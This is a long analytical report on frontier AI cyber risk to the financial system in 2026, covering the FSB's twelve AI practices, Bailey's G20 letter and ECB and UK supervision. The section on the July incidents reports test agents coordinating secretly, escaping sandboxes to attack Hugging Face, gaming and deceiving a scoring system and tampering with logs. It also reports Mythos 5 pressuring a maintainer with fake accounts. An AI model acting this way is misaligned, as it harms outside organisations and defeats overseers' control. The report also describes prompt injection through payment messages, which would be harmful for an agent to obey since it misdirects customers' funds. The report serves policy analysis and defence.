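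OpenAI moved faster abroad. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. In early June it opened the model to nine large British banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, according to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*. NatWest and Santander already had access under earlier agreements. National Technology News' *OpenAI shares frontier cyber model with Japan's largest banks* reported that Japan's three largest banks, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui, were also to receive the model. Bailey could not explain why the process differed between the two companies.

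A bank that built its defences around an AI model could also lose access to it without warning. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, which the company had put on general release three days earlier. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026).

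At the end of June Anthropic said it had permission to supply Mythos to trusted American organisations. By 14 July it had begun to supply Mythos 5 to some organisations abroad, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Harriet Rees, a banker whom the British government had appointed to advise on AI, told Seers that very few banks in Britain had received Mythos, and that most of these were the local operations of American lenders. The large British banks had no date for receiving access. Rees wanted Britain to develop its own models and build relationships with AI companies in other countries, including France and China.

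The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires EU banks to manage their technology risks but, as ActuIA pointed out, doesn't give them a right to the tools that might help.

These delays reflect a real difficulty, because each additional user is another possible source of a leak or a stolen account. Bailey accepted in his letter that some restriction on access was an important part of managing the risk, but he objected to restricting it along national lines. Banks trade with one another across borders and use the same software, so an American bank with Mythos can still suffer if a European bank without it fails to make a payment. He said in May that a country that had dealt with the problem only at its own banks would not be safe.

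### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

There is a good case that models like Mythos will make software safer. Their developers can give them to defenders first, and in the spring of 2026 they mostly did. When Mozilla repairs a flaw that Mythos found in Firefox, it protects everyone who installs the update. Mythos also found flaws that human experts had missed for years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, and in FFmpeg, a heavily tested open-source program. Bailey wrote to Hillier that the use of these models so far seemed primarily positive.

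Attackers also faced obstacles, because the strongest models were expensive to run at length and developers either restricted them to trusted users or added safeguards to block harmful requests. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that a criminal could not simply take Mythos home and plug it in. The targets in AISI's tests had hardly any defences, which suggests that ordinary precautions still matter. The National Cyber Security Centre likewise recommended installing updates quickly, controlling access, securing the network and preparing to recover from attacks.

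But after finding a flaw, defenders still have to test and install a repair, which is slow. If AI helps more with finding and exploiting flaws than with repairing them, it will favour attackers even when both sides have the same model. Small firms are likely to struggle most, since they have fewer specialists and less money for faster repairs. Banks that successfully defend themselves with AI may come to depend on two or three developers, a new form of the supplier concentration that the FSB has worried about since 2017.

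The defenders' head start is also temporary. The Bank of England expected restrictions on access to delay misuse more than prevent it, because criminals can get around safeguards, take over a customer's account or steal a model, and because models keep getting cheaper to run. The Bank cited AISI evidence that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by perhaps four to eight months. Users can often remove open-weight models' safeguards easily, and these models could become dangerous even before they caught up, since they cost less to run. In June the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI's cyber abilities were developing over months rather than years.

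If open-weight models lag by four to eight months, models comparable to Mythos, which was announced in April, would appear between August and December 2026. By mid-July, more than three months had passed since the announcement, and most large British banks had spent the first two without access to either Mythos or OpenAI's cyber model. Earlier access would have given them more time to test and install each repair. In a speech on the evening of 14 July, Bailey again urged the United States to cooperate more closely with other countries on frontier AI.

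## June to October 2026: twelve voluntary practices for financial firms

On 10 June 2026, while most large British banks were still waiting for Mythos, the FSB published a draft of twelve voluntary sound practices for adopting AI, meant for banks, insurers, fund managers and other financial firms. The FSB prepared them for the G20 under its American presidency and issued the final version on 15 October. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision and chair of the FSB committee responsible, said members had sped up their timetable because AI was changing so fast.

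The FSB had studied banks' use of AI since 2017, but AI agents were fairly new. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52 per cent of financial firms reported using them, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). More than half of those firms were only running pilots.

The FSB described the practices as a menu "not intended to establish an international standard". A firm can adapt a practice or use only those relevant to it, though the FSB expects more of a large bank with many connections to other firms than of a small one. Firms that follow the practices must still comply with national law.

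| Group | Practice | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of the whole firm | 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board and senior managers fit the use of AI to the firm's strategy and the risks it is willing to take |
| | 2. Governance and accountability | Gives people clear responsibility for AI |
| | 3. Risk management framework | Adds AI to its risk controls and records each use |
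| | 4. Organisational adaptability | Trains staff and revises its controls as AI changes |
| Managing each use of AI | 5. Materiality and risk assessment | Judges how important and how dangerous each use is, at the start and again later |
| | 6. Selection | Chooses a model that suits the task and its risks |
| | 7. Data governance | Keeps the data accurate, complete and secure |
| | 8. Explainability and transparency | Finds out how far people can understand the model's results, and informs those who need to know |
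| | 9. Performance management | Tests the system before and after it goes into use |
| | 10. Human oversight | Puts people in a position to step in |
| Cyber and supplier risk | 11. Cyber and technology risk | Protects its AI systems, rehearses attacks and considers AI tools for defence |
| | 12. Third-party risk | Checks its AI suppliers and plans for losing them |

### How much a use of AI matters

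At a hypothetical bank, automatic checks stop 400 outgoing payments a day for problems such as a wrong account number or a mismatched name. Staff read the customer's instructions, correct each payment and send it. The bank wants an AI agent to do this work, using a model rented from an outside developer.

Under the first four practices, the board decides whether agents may work on payments. The FSB suggests that boards consider banning some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas. The bank then makes a manager responsible for the agent, has it checked by people who did not build it, and adds it to an inventory of its AI systems. Some large banks record which tools each agent can access and certify it for a defined set of tasks. Some banks that use little AI keep their inventory in a spreadsheet.

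Under the fifth practice, the bank assesses both the materiality and the risk of a use of AI. Materiality is the use's importance to the bank's survival, its critical operations and its ability to meet its main legal obligations. Risk is the use's potential to harm the bank or its customers, so an immaterial use can still be dangerous.

Suppose in a three-month pilot the agent only suggests corrections, and staff enter them by hand. If the agent breaks down, staff return to their old method and every payment still goes out, so the agent has low materiality. It is still high-risk because it reads customers' account details and could expose them. If the bank later lets the agent correct all 400 payments itself, its materiality rises. The FSB therefore wants firms to repeat the assessment at regular intervals and at milestones such as this one.

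The bank should estimate the risk before any controls (inherent risk) and the risk that remains after them (residual risk). If it recorded only residual risk, nobody could see how much depended on the controls working. The FSB did not provide a scoring scale, so two banks could rate the same agent differently and both claim to follow the practice. Very different firms can therefore adopt the practice easily, but a supervisor would find it hard to use to compare them.

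Practices 6 to 9 cover choosing and testing the system. Ordinary software may be able to fix an account number with a missing digit at lower cost than an agent, and staff can see exactly how it does so. For harder cases, the bank should set its pass mark before it sees the test results. It should run the same task several times to check that the results are stable, and have testers try to get the agent to take forbidden actions. One of the FSB's hypothetical firms bars its agent from all financial transactions until it has tested the agent further.

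The bank can also ask the agent to record its reasons for each correction. Such a record helps, but in an example about an insurer, the FSB warned that a language model's description of its steps may not match the steps it followed.

### Two banks' results

The FSB included case studies from unnamed firms. Staff at one large international bank developed an agent in three months to detect new kinds of fraud. The bank was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day from payments and its digital services. The agent looks for suspicious patterns, assesses how serious they are and drafts rules for catching them. The bank's fraud analysts must approve every rule before it takes effect.

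The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses in the first half of the 2026 financial year were more than 20 per cent lower than a year earlier. The FSB says the agent contributed to the fall, but comparing two half-years cannot show by how much, because the bank's other defences and the criminals' methods may have changed too.

Another large international bank developed a machine learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the non-AI model already in use. In tests the new model did not consistently do better, and stability was one of its weaknesses. Its training data also did not represent the data it would process in use, and its complexity made it harder to assess. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. This is probably the more useful case for a supervisor, because testing changed the bank's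 decision.

### When a person has to approve

The FSB considers human oversight effective only if the people doing it have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It described several arrangements. With a "human in the loop", a person approves every decision, which might suit health insurance claims. With a "human on the loop", the system works alone and a person steps in periodically or when needed, for instance when a customer using a chatbot becomes frustrated. Highly autonomous agents may need a "human in command", who sets limits on what they may do. A firm can also add a way for customers to appeal and a kill switch that stops the system or hands its work back to people.

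The choice depends partly on staff time. If checking one of the agent's corrections takes two minutes, checking all 400 takes more than 13 hours a day. The FSB's draft suggested requiring human approval for transactions above a certain value. If the bank sets the limit at £10,000 and 60 of the payments exceed it, the checks take two hours a day.

If the agent gets one payment in 200 wrong, whatever its size, it makes two mistakes a day on average, and 1.7 of them are among the 340 payments that nobody checks. These mistakes are small, but a value limit works much less well against a criminal. Someone who tricked the agent into sending 1,000 payments of £9,900 could take £9.9 million without triggering an approval. The draft also suggested denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each transaction. That would make the theft much harder, but it would bring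 back much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

People also get used to agreeing with a machine that is nearly always right. The FSB suggested looking into cases where staff approve everything an agent recommends. In the example, a reviewer who sees 60 payments a day will see 1,200 in 20 working days, about six of them wrong. The chance that none is wrong is 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 400. If the reviewer has rejected nothing, the bank has good reason to suspect that the reviewer isn't really checking the payments.

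As firms run more agents, real-time human monitoring becomes impractical, and the FSB accepted that AI may have to do some of the monitoring. The firm remains accountable for the results either way.

### Cyber risk and frontier models

A fraudster could hide an instruction in the message attached to a payment, telling the agent to change the account number. This is called prompt injection. Under practice 11, the bank gives the agent only the permissions it needs, so it might let the agent read the stopped payments but not add new payees. The bank also uses several layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose everything.

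Much of the rest is ordinary security work that AI has made more urgent. The FSB wants firms to install updates "promptly but securely" and to check whether they can keep up with faster attacks. If a flaw has no fix yet, a firm can use virtual patching, which blocks attempts to exploit the flaw without removing it.

Firms should also include AI in their cyber exercises. In Britain, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group keeps a library of severe but plausible scenarios for such exercises and added AI to it in 2026. In one scenario, an attacker uses AI agents to get around a firm's controls and create staff accounts, then uses the accounts for large-scale theft and fraud.

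In its press release of 10 June, the FSB (2026) said that the practices were "not developed to address recent risks that have emerged related to frontier AI models", but that some of them would help firms respond to those risks. The draft does not include this disclaimer, and it deals with such models more than the press release suggests. A footnote mentions AI models that can find security flaws and write working attacks on their own. The chapter on cyber risk says that established security measures can be effective even against advanced models, and cites the British authorities' joint statement of May.

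The disclaimer is accurate in a narrower sense, because the draft advises banks on what to do once dangerous models exist but does not cover what a developer should test before releasing one or who should get it first. This limits even the defensive advice, since the FSB suggested that firms consider using advanced AI models to find and repair their own flaws, and a bank can do that only if the developer, and for Mythos also the American government, gives it access.

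### Dependence on the developer

The bank in the example does not control the model its agent runs on, and the developer may change the model soon after the bank tests it. Under Practice 12, the bank should investigate the developer before signing a contract and secure rights to information, audits and an orderly exit. Some banks also require suppliers to notify them of changes, and they check the release notes for new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved.

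The bank can learn about the model from the developer's model card, which describes what the model can do and where it fails. It can also ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which requires an outside audit against an international standard for managing AI. The FSB noted that these tools are generally not designed for finance. A model card may explain how the developer built the model but not how a bank can safely connect it to payment systems.

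If the developer will not provide enough information, the bank can test more, begin with less important tasks or supervise the agent more closely. If none of that reduces the risk enough, it can decide not to use the model. A small bank has little business to withdraw, so its refusal would put little pressure on the developer. Legal duties on the developer would help the bank more. The FSB pointed out that some jurisdictions already require developers to disclose a model's capabilities and limits, or to report incidents.

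The bank also needs a plan for losing the developer altogether. The plan may be to switch to another supplier or do the work by hand. If correcting a payment by hand takes six minutes, 400 payments take 40 hours, a full day's work for at least five people. A bank that has moved those people to other jobs cannot restore the service quickly.

A plan that works for one bank may also fail when many use it. If ten banks rent from the same developer and name the same rival as their backup, all ten will turn to the rival at once when the developer fails, and it may not have enough computing power for them. The FSB asked each firm to manage its own concentration risk and suggested joint exercises with suppliers to deal with the wider problem. But a bank usually cannot see its competitors' plans, so supervisors need to find the overlap.

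### The consultation

The FSB presented the draft at an online event on 7 July and accepted comments until 22 July. The FSB (2026) lists responses from about 120 organisations and individuals, including JPMorgan Chase, UBS, Visa, Mastercard, many trade associations and many small technology and consulting companies. Finance Watch and Better Markets, which campaign for stricter financial regulation, also responded.

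Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. Respondents could ask the FSB not to publish their comments, and techUK and the US Chamber of Commerce, which did respond, have technology companies as members. Still, the developers had little reason to take part. The FSB asked seven questions, on topics such as the balance of the practices, the usefulness of the case studies and the clarity of the glossary, but did not ask whether AI suppliers should have stronger duties.

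The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and other financial firms, asked in its response for an approach based on principles, proportionate to the risk and neutral between technologies (GFMA, 2026). It did not want the practices or the case studies to become prescriptive.

Although the practices are voluntary, supervisors can still judge firms against them. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, predicted that the practices would probably influence supervisors and advised financial firms to compare their own controls with them. A bank that ignored the practices would break no rule, but an examiner might ask it to explain why.

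### What changed in October

On 12 October Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the FSB's work on AI and stablecoins, ahead of their meeting in Bangkok. The FSB published the final practices three days later. There were still twelve, all for financial firms. The FSB presented them as a toolkit that firms could tailor and build into their existing controls, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). This flexibility suits GFMA's members, though the June draft had already allowed it.

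The main changes concerned agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported that the FSB had strengthened the part on agents because of the comments it received, firms' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks and controls they bring. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had also added to policymakers' worries about AI systems that get around safeguards.

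The FSB now called more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses. It also told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. In June, human approval for high-risk actions had been one item in a long list of steps that some firms take. In the payments example, such triggers are better than a value limit alone because the bank could require approval whenever the agent changes the receiving account, whatever the amount. A criminal could then not avoid the check by keeping each payment below £10,000.

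The FSB also dropped its June suggestion that, as firms used more agents, they could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison makes some sense, since an agent, like a new clerk, needs an identity, limited permissions and somebody to check its work. But an agent told to clear the queue by five o'clock might guess at missing account numbers to get it done, which a manager can assume a clerk would not do. In the final text, the FSB instead warned firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

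According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB also warned that an agent's abilities can change, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. For example, a bank that gave its payments agent access to email would need to reassess the risks even if the model had not changed.

Other parts of the advice changed little. Firms should still match the amount of human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reported. The FSB also still warns that avoiding AI has its own risks, including being less able to detect cyber threats. It plans to update the practices as the technology develops.

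## August 2026: the letter asking the G20 for rules on model release

The FSB's twelve practices apply once a bank has a model to use. They could not have prevented the incidents of July 2026, when AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests by developers and a government institute. By the end of August, Bailey was asking governments to deal with how developers build and release such models.

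### The July incidents

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack software when they broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had approved. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

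No human had told the agents to do it. OpenAI initially reported that their goal was to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but the investigators thought the main goal was to learn how the scoring worked. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

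The direct harm was a break-in at another company, and there is no sign that it hurt any bank. But a bank that runs an open-weight model may well have downloaded it from Hugging Face, so the attack hit the kind of shared supplier that financial regulators worry about. The break-in also partly addresses a doubt about the spring tests, in which AISI's models attacked simulated networks that nobody was defending.

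Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, lists cyber evaluations at Anthropic, Meta and AISI in which models also took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. Its testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the case is better evidence about the dangers of testing than about what an ordinary customer could do with Mythos. Anthropic had also reported cases in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

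The FSB published Bailey's letter on 31 August. The same day, OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, according to *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

### What Bailey claimed

The two-page letter is dated 28 August. Its emphasis on AI was new, since Bailey's previous two letters had concentrated on the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. He wrote that "recent developments" had shown him how many countries were unprepared, but did not directly discuss the Hugging Face break-in. The phrase could refer to the July incidents, the American restrictions on Mythos or both. The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* mentioned both as background.

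Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern, which does not necessarily make it the largest. He also warned about government debt, private credit and investors' growing use of borrowed money. On cyber risk, he wrote only that frontier AI "may" change the speed, scale and economics of attacks. For example, if an attack costs £50,000 and has a 1 in 20 chance of success, it is worthwhile only if the criminal expects a successful attack to bring in more than £1 million. If AI reduces the cost to £5,000, that threshold falls to £100,000, and many smaller firms become worth attacking.

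The evidence in August justified the word "may". Martin reported that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more security updates, but that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Perhaps defenders were keeping ahead, or criminals did not yet have models good enough to use the flaws. A low number of attacks is consistent with either explanation, but the two call for different policies.

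A successful attack could still do very large damage. Britain's National Risk Register includes a scenario in which attackers overwrite the hard drives of important financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money. The scenario does not depend on AI, but it helps explain why Bailey wanted firms to be able to rebuild their systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them.

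Bailey next claimed that the harm would cross borders. It could spread through technology suppliers that serve several countries, shared infrastructure and international business between banks, according to InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026). This is hard to dispute, because a serious failure at a large bank or cloud company could already spread in these ways.

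He went further and argued that differences between countries in law, cyber capability and capacity to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability", as quoted by Vasques (2026) in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*. He is probably right about recovery. If one bank can restore its payments in four hours but a foreign bank that owes it money needs four days, the first bank will reopen but go unpaid until the second recovers.

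Differences in release rules also matter because a criminal can use the most capable model available from any country. Strict rules in 23 of the FSB's 24 member countries and jurisdictions would achieve little if a developer in the remaining one could freely release an equally capable model. But only a few countries have developers at the frontier, so an agreement among them would provide most of the protection, even if other governments did nothing. Bailey calls for action "on a global basis" without distinguishing between recovery, which every country has to organise for itself, and release, which depends mainly on the United States and China.

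His last claim was that many jurisdictions lack protocols for the development, release and deployment of advanced models. Some, such as the EU, already had some rules. Including development matters because OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A rule that took effect only when a company offered a model to customers would not have applied to them.

### What he asked for

Bailey asked governments to take "appropriate steps" to support safe and responsible release and deployment, but did not specify them. He wrote that this should be a priority "in my view", so the request was his own, not a position the FSB's members had agreed on.

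PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interpreted the letter as a call to move safety controls "further upstream", from the banks that use models to the developers that make them. Authorities would ensure that developers have adequate testing, security and release procedures before a highly capable model becomes widely available. This is a reasonable interpretation of what Bailey wanted, but it is more specific than anything he wrote.

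He was much more specific about what financial firms and their technology suppliers should do. He said they should expect to find more flaws and to install updates faster, and should improve how they respond to attacks. They should also prepare for several firms, or a supplier they share, going down at the same time. British banks had already received nearly all of this advice in May and July.

InfoCom reported that the FSB was examining how financial firms could safely use frontier models for cyber defence and how they could better respond to and recover from severe disruption. Both subjects are within the FSB's mandate, but neither concerns the release of models. Bailey was asking governments to set rules on model release, which the FSB itself had no plans to work on.

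### What a release protocol would have to settle

Bailey did not define safe release. The following list is an analysis of what a usable protocol would have to specify, based on the incidents and disputes of 2026. It is not an FSB proposal.

1. Who tests the model. The developer knows it best but loses money if it fails. Outsiders are more independent, but they need the developer's cooperation. METR and Redwood's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report, although they said that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Countries would also need to accept one another's results. If 24 jurisdictions each tested a model for two weeks, one after another, they would need 48 weeks, long enough for several more powerful models to appear.

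2. Which results delay release. The testers should set the limit before they see any results, and run enough tests to apply it fairly. Suppose the rule is to delay any model that takes over a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. With ten attempts, a model whose true success rate is 40 per cent would face a delay 37 per cent of the time, while a more dangerous one with a true rate of 60 per cent would escape it 17 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts, both errors fall to 3 per cent or less. The July incident adds a further difficulty, because OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the scoring system and tamper with logs. A protocol would have to require checks that the score is genuine.

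3. Who gets early access to fix flaws, and for how long. A delay helps only if banks and software companies use the time for repairs. If a bank needs 30 days to test and install an update but gets the model only 21 days before criminals do, it is exposed for at least nine days. Giving access to more organisations protects more of them but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the model or losing control of an account, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. With so few places available, it would make sense to give them first to the organisations whose failure would do the most damage, such as clearing houses and the makers of widely used software, wherever they are. In the spring of 2026 nationality counted for more.

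4. How testers contain the model. A test of dangerous abilities is itself dangerous, so the protocol has to apply before release. It would have to state when a model may have internet access, who watches it during the test and whom the testers must warn if it gets out. Government testers would need to follow the same rules as developers, since one of the July incidents happened at AISI.

5. Who can order a halt. The developer can stop a test fastest, but it may hesitate if stopping would delay a profitable product. A government can act against the developer's wishes, as the United States did in June with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That order also shows why a protocol should cover what happens to customers. A bank that uses a model to find flaws in its software might need notice or a temporary exemption. For an open-weight model, any decision to stop has to come before publication.

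6. What the developer reports afterwards, and to whom. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Good investigations take time. The one into the Hugging Face break-in appeared 44 days after the end of the week in question. A bank that needs to protect itself cannot wait that long, so the protocol would probably need two reports: a short confidential warning within hours or days to those at risk, and a full account later. If the incident revealed a software flaw, the public account should wait until there is a repair.

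Early access and the power to halt are probably the hardest of these to settle internationally, because governments would be deciding whose companies get an advantage and whose have to stop. Incident reporting looks easier, because banks in many countries already report serious cyber incidents to their supervisors, and a government can share a warning without giving up control over its own developers.

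### The response in Asheville and Bangkok

G20 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville on 31 August and 1 September. On the first day they mainly discussed risks to the world economy from tensions in the Middle East and ways to speed up growth led by the private sector, according to Adnkronos' *G20 Finance Leaders Kick Off Meeting in U.S* (2026).

The G20 (2026) chair's statement, issued afterwards, did not take up Bailey's request and made no commitment on testing or releasing models. Ministers welcomed investment in AI and wrote that economies which embraced its "responsible development, adoption, and diffusion" would probably set the pace of growth. They acknowledged "potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks" and looked forward to the FSB's final sound practices. They were also concerned about fraudsters' use of AI. They mentioned AI and cyber resilience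 together only to encourage the use of AI to strengthen defences.

The meeting ended without a consensus declaration because China objected to four of the statement's 17 paragraphs. Those four dealt with shipping and supply chains, trade imbalances and government debt. China and the other members present accepted every paragraph that mentions AI, so China's objections do not explain why the statement contains no commitment on model release. It is not clear whether anyone proposed one during the drafting.

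The host's priorities are a more likely explanation. Kirton (2026), in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*, writes that the American presidency wanted to concentrate on growth and deregulation. He counted 41 commitments in the statement, one about AI itself and another related to it. He concluded that the finance ministers had largely left AI to the G20's innovation ministers, whose meeting began in Chapel Hill on 1 September.

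The innovation ministers were even more positive about the technology. Their statement from Chapel Hill (G20, 2026) opens with the prosperity that emerging technologies could bring if people deploy them in a "secure and reliable manner". The ministers then called for policies that promote innovation throughout a technology's development and for the use of AI in public services.

In his October letter, before the Bangkok meeting, Bailey told the finance ministers that the safe adoption of AI in the financial system would be prominent on the FSB's agenda the following year, according to Swissinfo's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad*. He was returning to what banks do with AI, where the FSB has clear authority.

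There is no sign that G20 ministers agreed anything on model release in Bangkok either. G7 finance ministers did respond to the cyber threat, agreeing to hold tabletop exercises in which officials talk through a simulated AI-driven attack and test whether their existing procedures work. Banks and other private firms may take part in some of them, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. These exercises should improve coordination during an attack, and finance ministries can run them without anyone else's permission. However, they will not change which models criminals can obtain, and China is not a G7 member.

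The Financial Stability Board's *Reports to the G20* lists the papers the FSB sent to ministers in the weeks after the August letter. They include papers on stablecoins, public support for failing banks, the modernisation of financial regulation and the sound practices for AI, but none on model release. The G20 can next take up Bailey's request at its summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Whether model release is the FSB's business

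One objection to the letter is that a financial body should not tell governments how to regulate AI developers. The FSB has no staff who can test a frontier model, and finance ministers seldom run technology policy. Nearly everything affects financial stability, including wars, epidemics and power cuts, so a body with authority over whatever might hurt banks would have no limits. Financial regulators might also design release rules around the needs of banks, which could give hospitals and water companies lower priority for early access.

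The argument for central banks speaking up is that finance bears much of the cost when a model release goes wrong. A developer earns money from an early release, while banks, their customers and possibly taxpayers pay for an attack that the model makes easier. Supervisors can tell banks to spend more on defence, but that doesn't change the developer's incentives. Someone has to point this out to governments, and central banks have a direct interest in doing so because they would have to lend to solvent banks during a panic. Fitzgerald also mentions an open letter in which more than 1,300 technology workers warned that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI.

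The FSB has also dealt with outside threats before. It lists climate-related risks among its areas of work, although it has no say over how countries produce energy. In his letter, Bailey similarly asked governments to act and claimed no power over developers for the FSB.

So the objection fails against the letter, but it would be a strong one if the FSB began to write technical tests for AI models. Financial authorities have a reason to be heard because they bear the cost of an attack, but that doesn't mean they know how to tell whether a model is dangerous.

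Supervisors can find out some things that AI testers usually don't know, such as which software many banks share, how long those banks need to install an update and which payment systems have no substitute. A government could use that information to judge how much of a head start defenders need. Bailey's letter would have been harder for ministers to ignore if he had asked for a specific number of weeks.

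## September to November 2026: what supervisors required of banks and suppliers

G20 ministers made no commitment on model release in the autumn of 2026, but supervisors could make demands of banks without one. The European Central Bank (ECB) had told the largest eurozone banks to send it, by 31 October, their plans for defending against AI-enabled attacks. In November the British authorities published draft guidance on cyber risk for most of the financial sector.

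### The ECB's deadline

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, set the deadline in a letter to bank chief executives on 7 July. She described the new models as a long-term shift that made existing risks faster and larger (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). According to *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (Euronews, 2026), the letter went to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly. These include the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*).

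Buch relied on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and already obliges banks to manage technology risks and prepare for recovery. As an EU regulation, DORA applies directly in every member state, so the ECB could avoid the slow process of turning a Basel standard into national rules.

Each plan had to set out concrete measures, their funding and staffing, who was responsible for them, and a timetable. In the short term, banks were to protect systems reachable from the internet, install more updates more quickly, and improve their monitoring. They also had to check whether their suppliers were ready to do the same. Over the longer term, the ECB wanted banks to replace technology that its makers no longer support, and to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. It suggested exercises simulating attacks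 that use unknown flaws or destroy data. Banks could also consider whether their lending policies still reflected the risk, for instance, of a cyber attack stopping a borrower's factory.

The ECB suggested that banks use AI tools to find flaws, with human oversight. But eurozone banks still had no access to Mythos when the letter went out, according to Channel NewsAsia's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*.

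Writing the plans took time from the specialists who install the updates. AFME, a trade body for large banks in Europe, asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks and to cancel its annual questionnaire on technology risk. The ECB moved the questionnaire from September to February 2027 and offered to consider other changes case by case. It also told banks to address without delay the security weaknesses that earlier inspections had found.

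The October deadline applied only to the plans, and each bank proposed its own dates for the work. Each bank's supervisory team would then discuss the plan and monitor progress, while the ECB would compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. The ECB had planned no penalties for banks that failed to comply, but it could use the plans to intervene at weak banks, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026).

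Three weeks after the deadline, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's annual review had found deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders and that nearly three quarters had received poor scores. The 92 per cent figure means little by itself, because an inspector can find some fault at almost any large bank. The poor scores are more worrying, though they probably reflect the banks' condition before they had carried out much of their plans.

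### London and Washington

The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve took a softer line on the day of Buch's letter. Bailey called the ECB's warning sensible but said of the Bank of England's approach, "It's not about issuing edicts". He preferred to bring banks together to share what they knew about their vulnerabilities. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman spoke of "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI and focused on helping banks innovate.

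The authorities differed less on what banks should do. Buch's letter refers banks to the British joint statement of May and to advice from cyber agencies in Singapore, Canada and Australia. Under the ECB's approach, a supervisor with 110 plans can see which banks are behind and which suppliers appear repeatedly. Bailey's approach requires less paperwork, and banks may speak more openly about a flaw if they don't have to put it in a document for their supervisor. A large American bank has to satisfy the ECB in Frankfurt whatever the Federal Reserve asks of it at home.

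### The British consultation

British regulators moved closer to the ECB's approach on 19 November, when the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA published draft guidance for comment. It covers banks, building societies, large investment firms, insurers and market infrastructures, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). It also covers some firms that only the FCA regulates, and will cover certain cryptoasset firms from October 2027. The guidance does not apply to the British branches of foreign firms, but regulators may refer to it when assessing the defences a branch gets from its parent.

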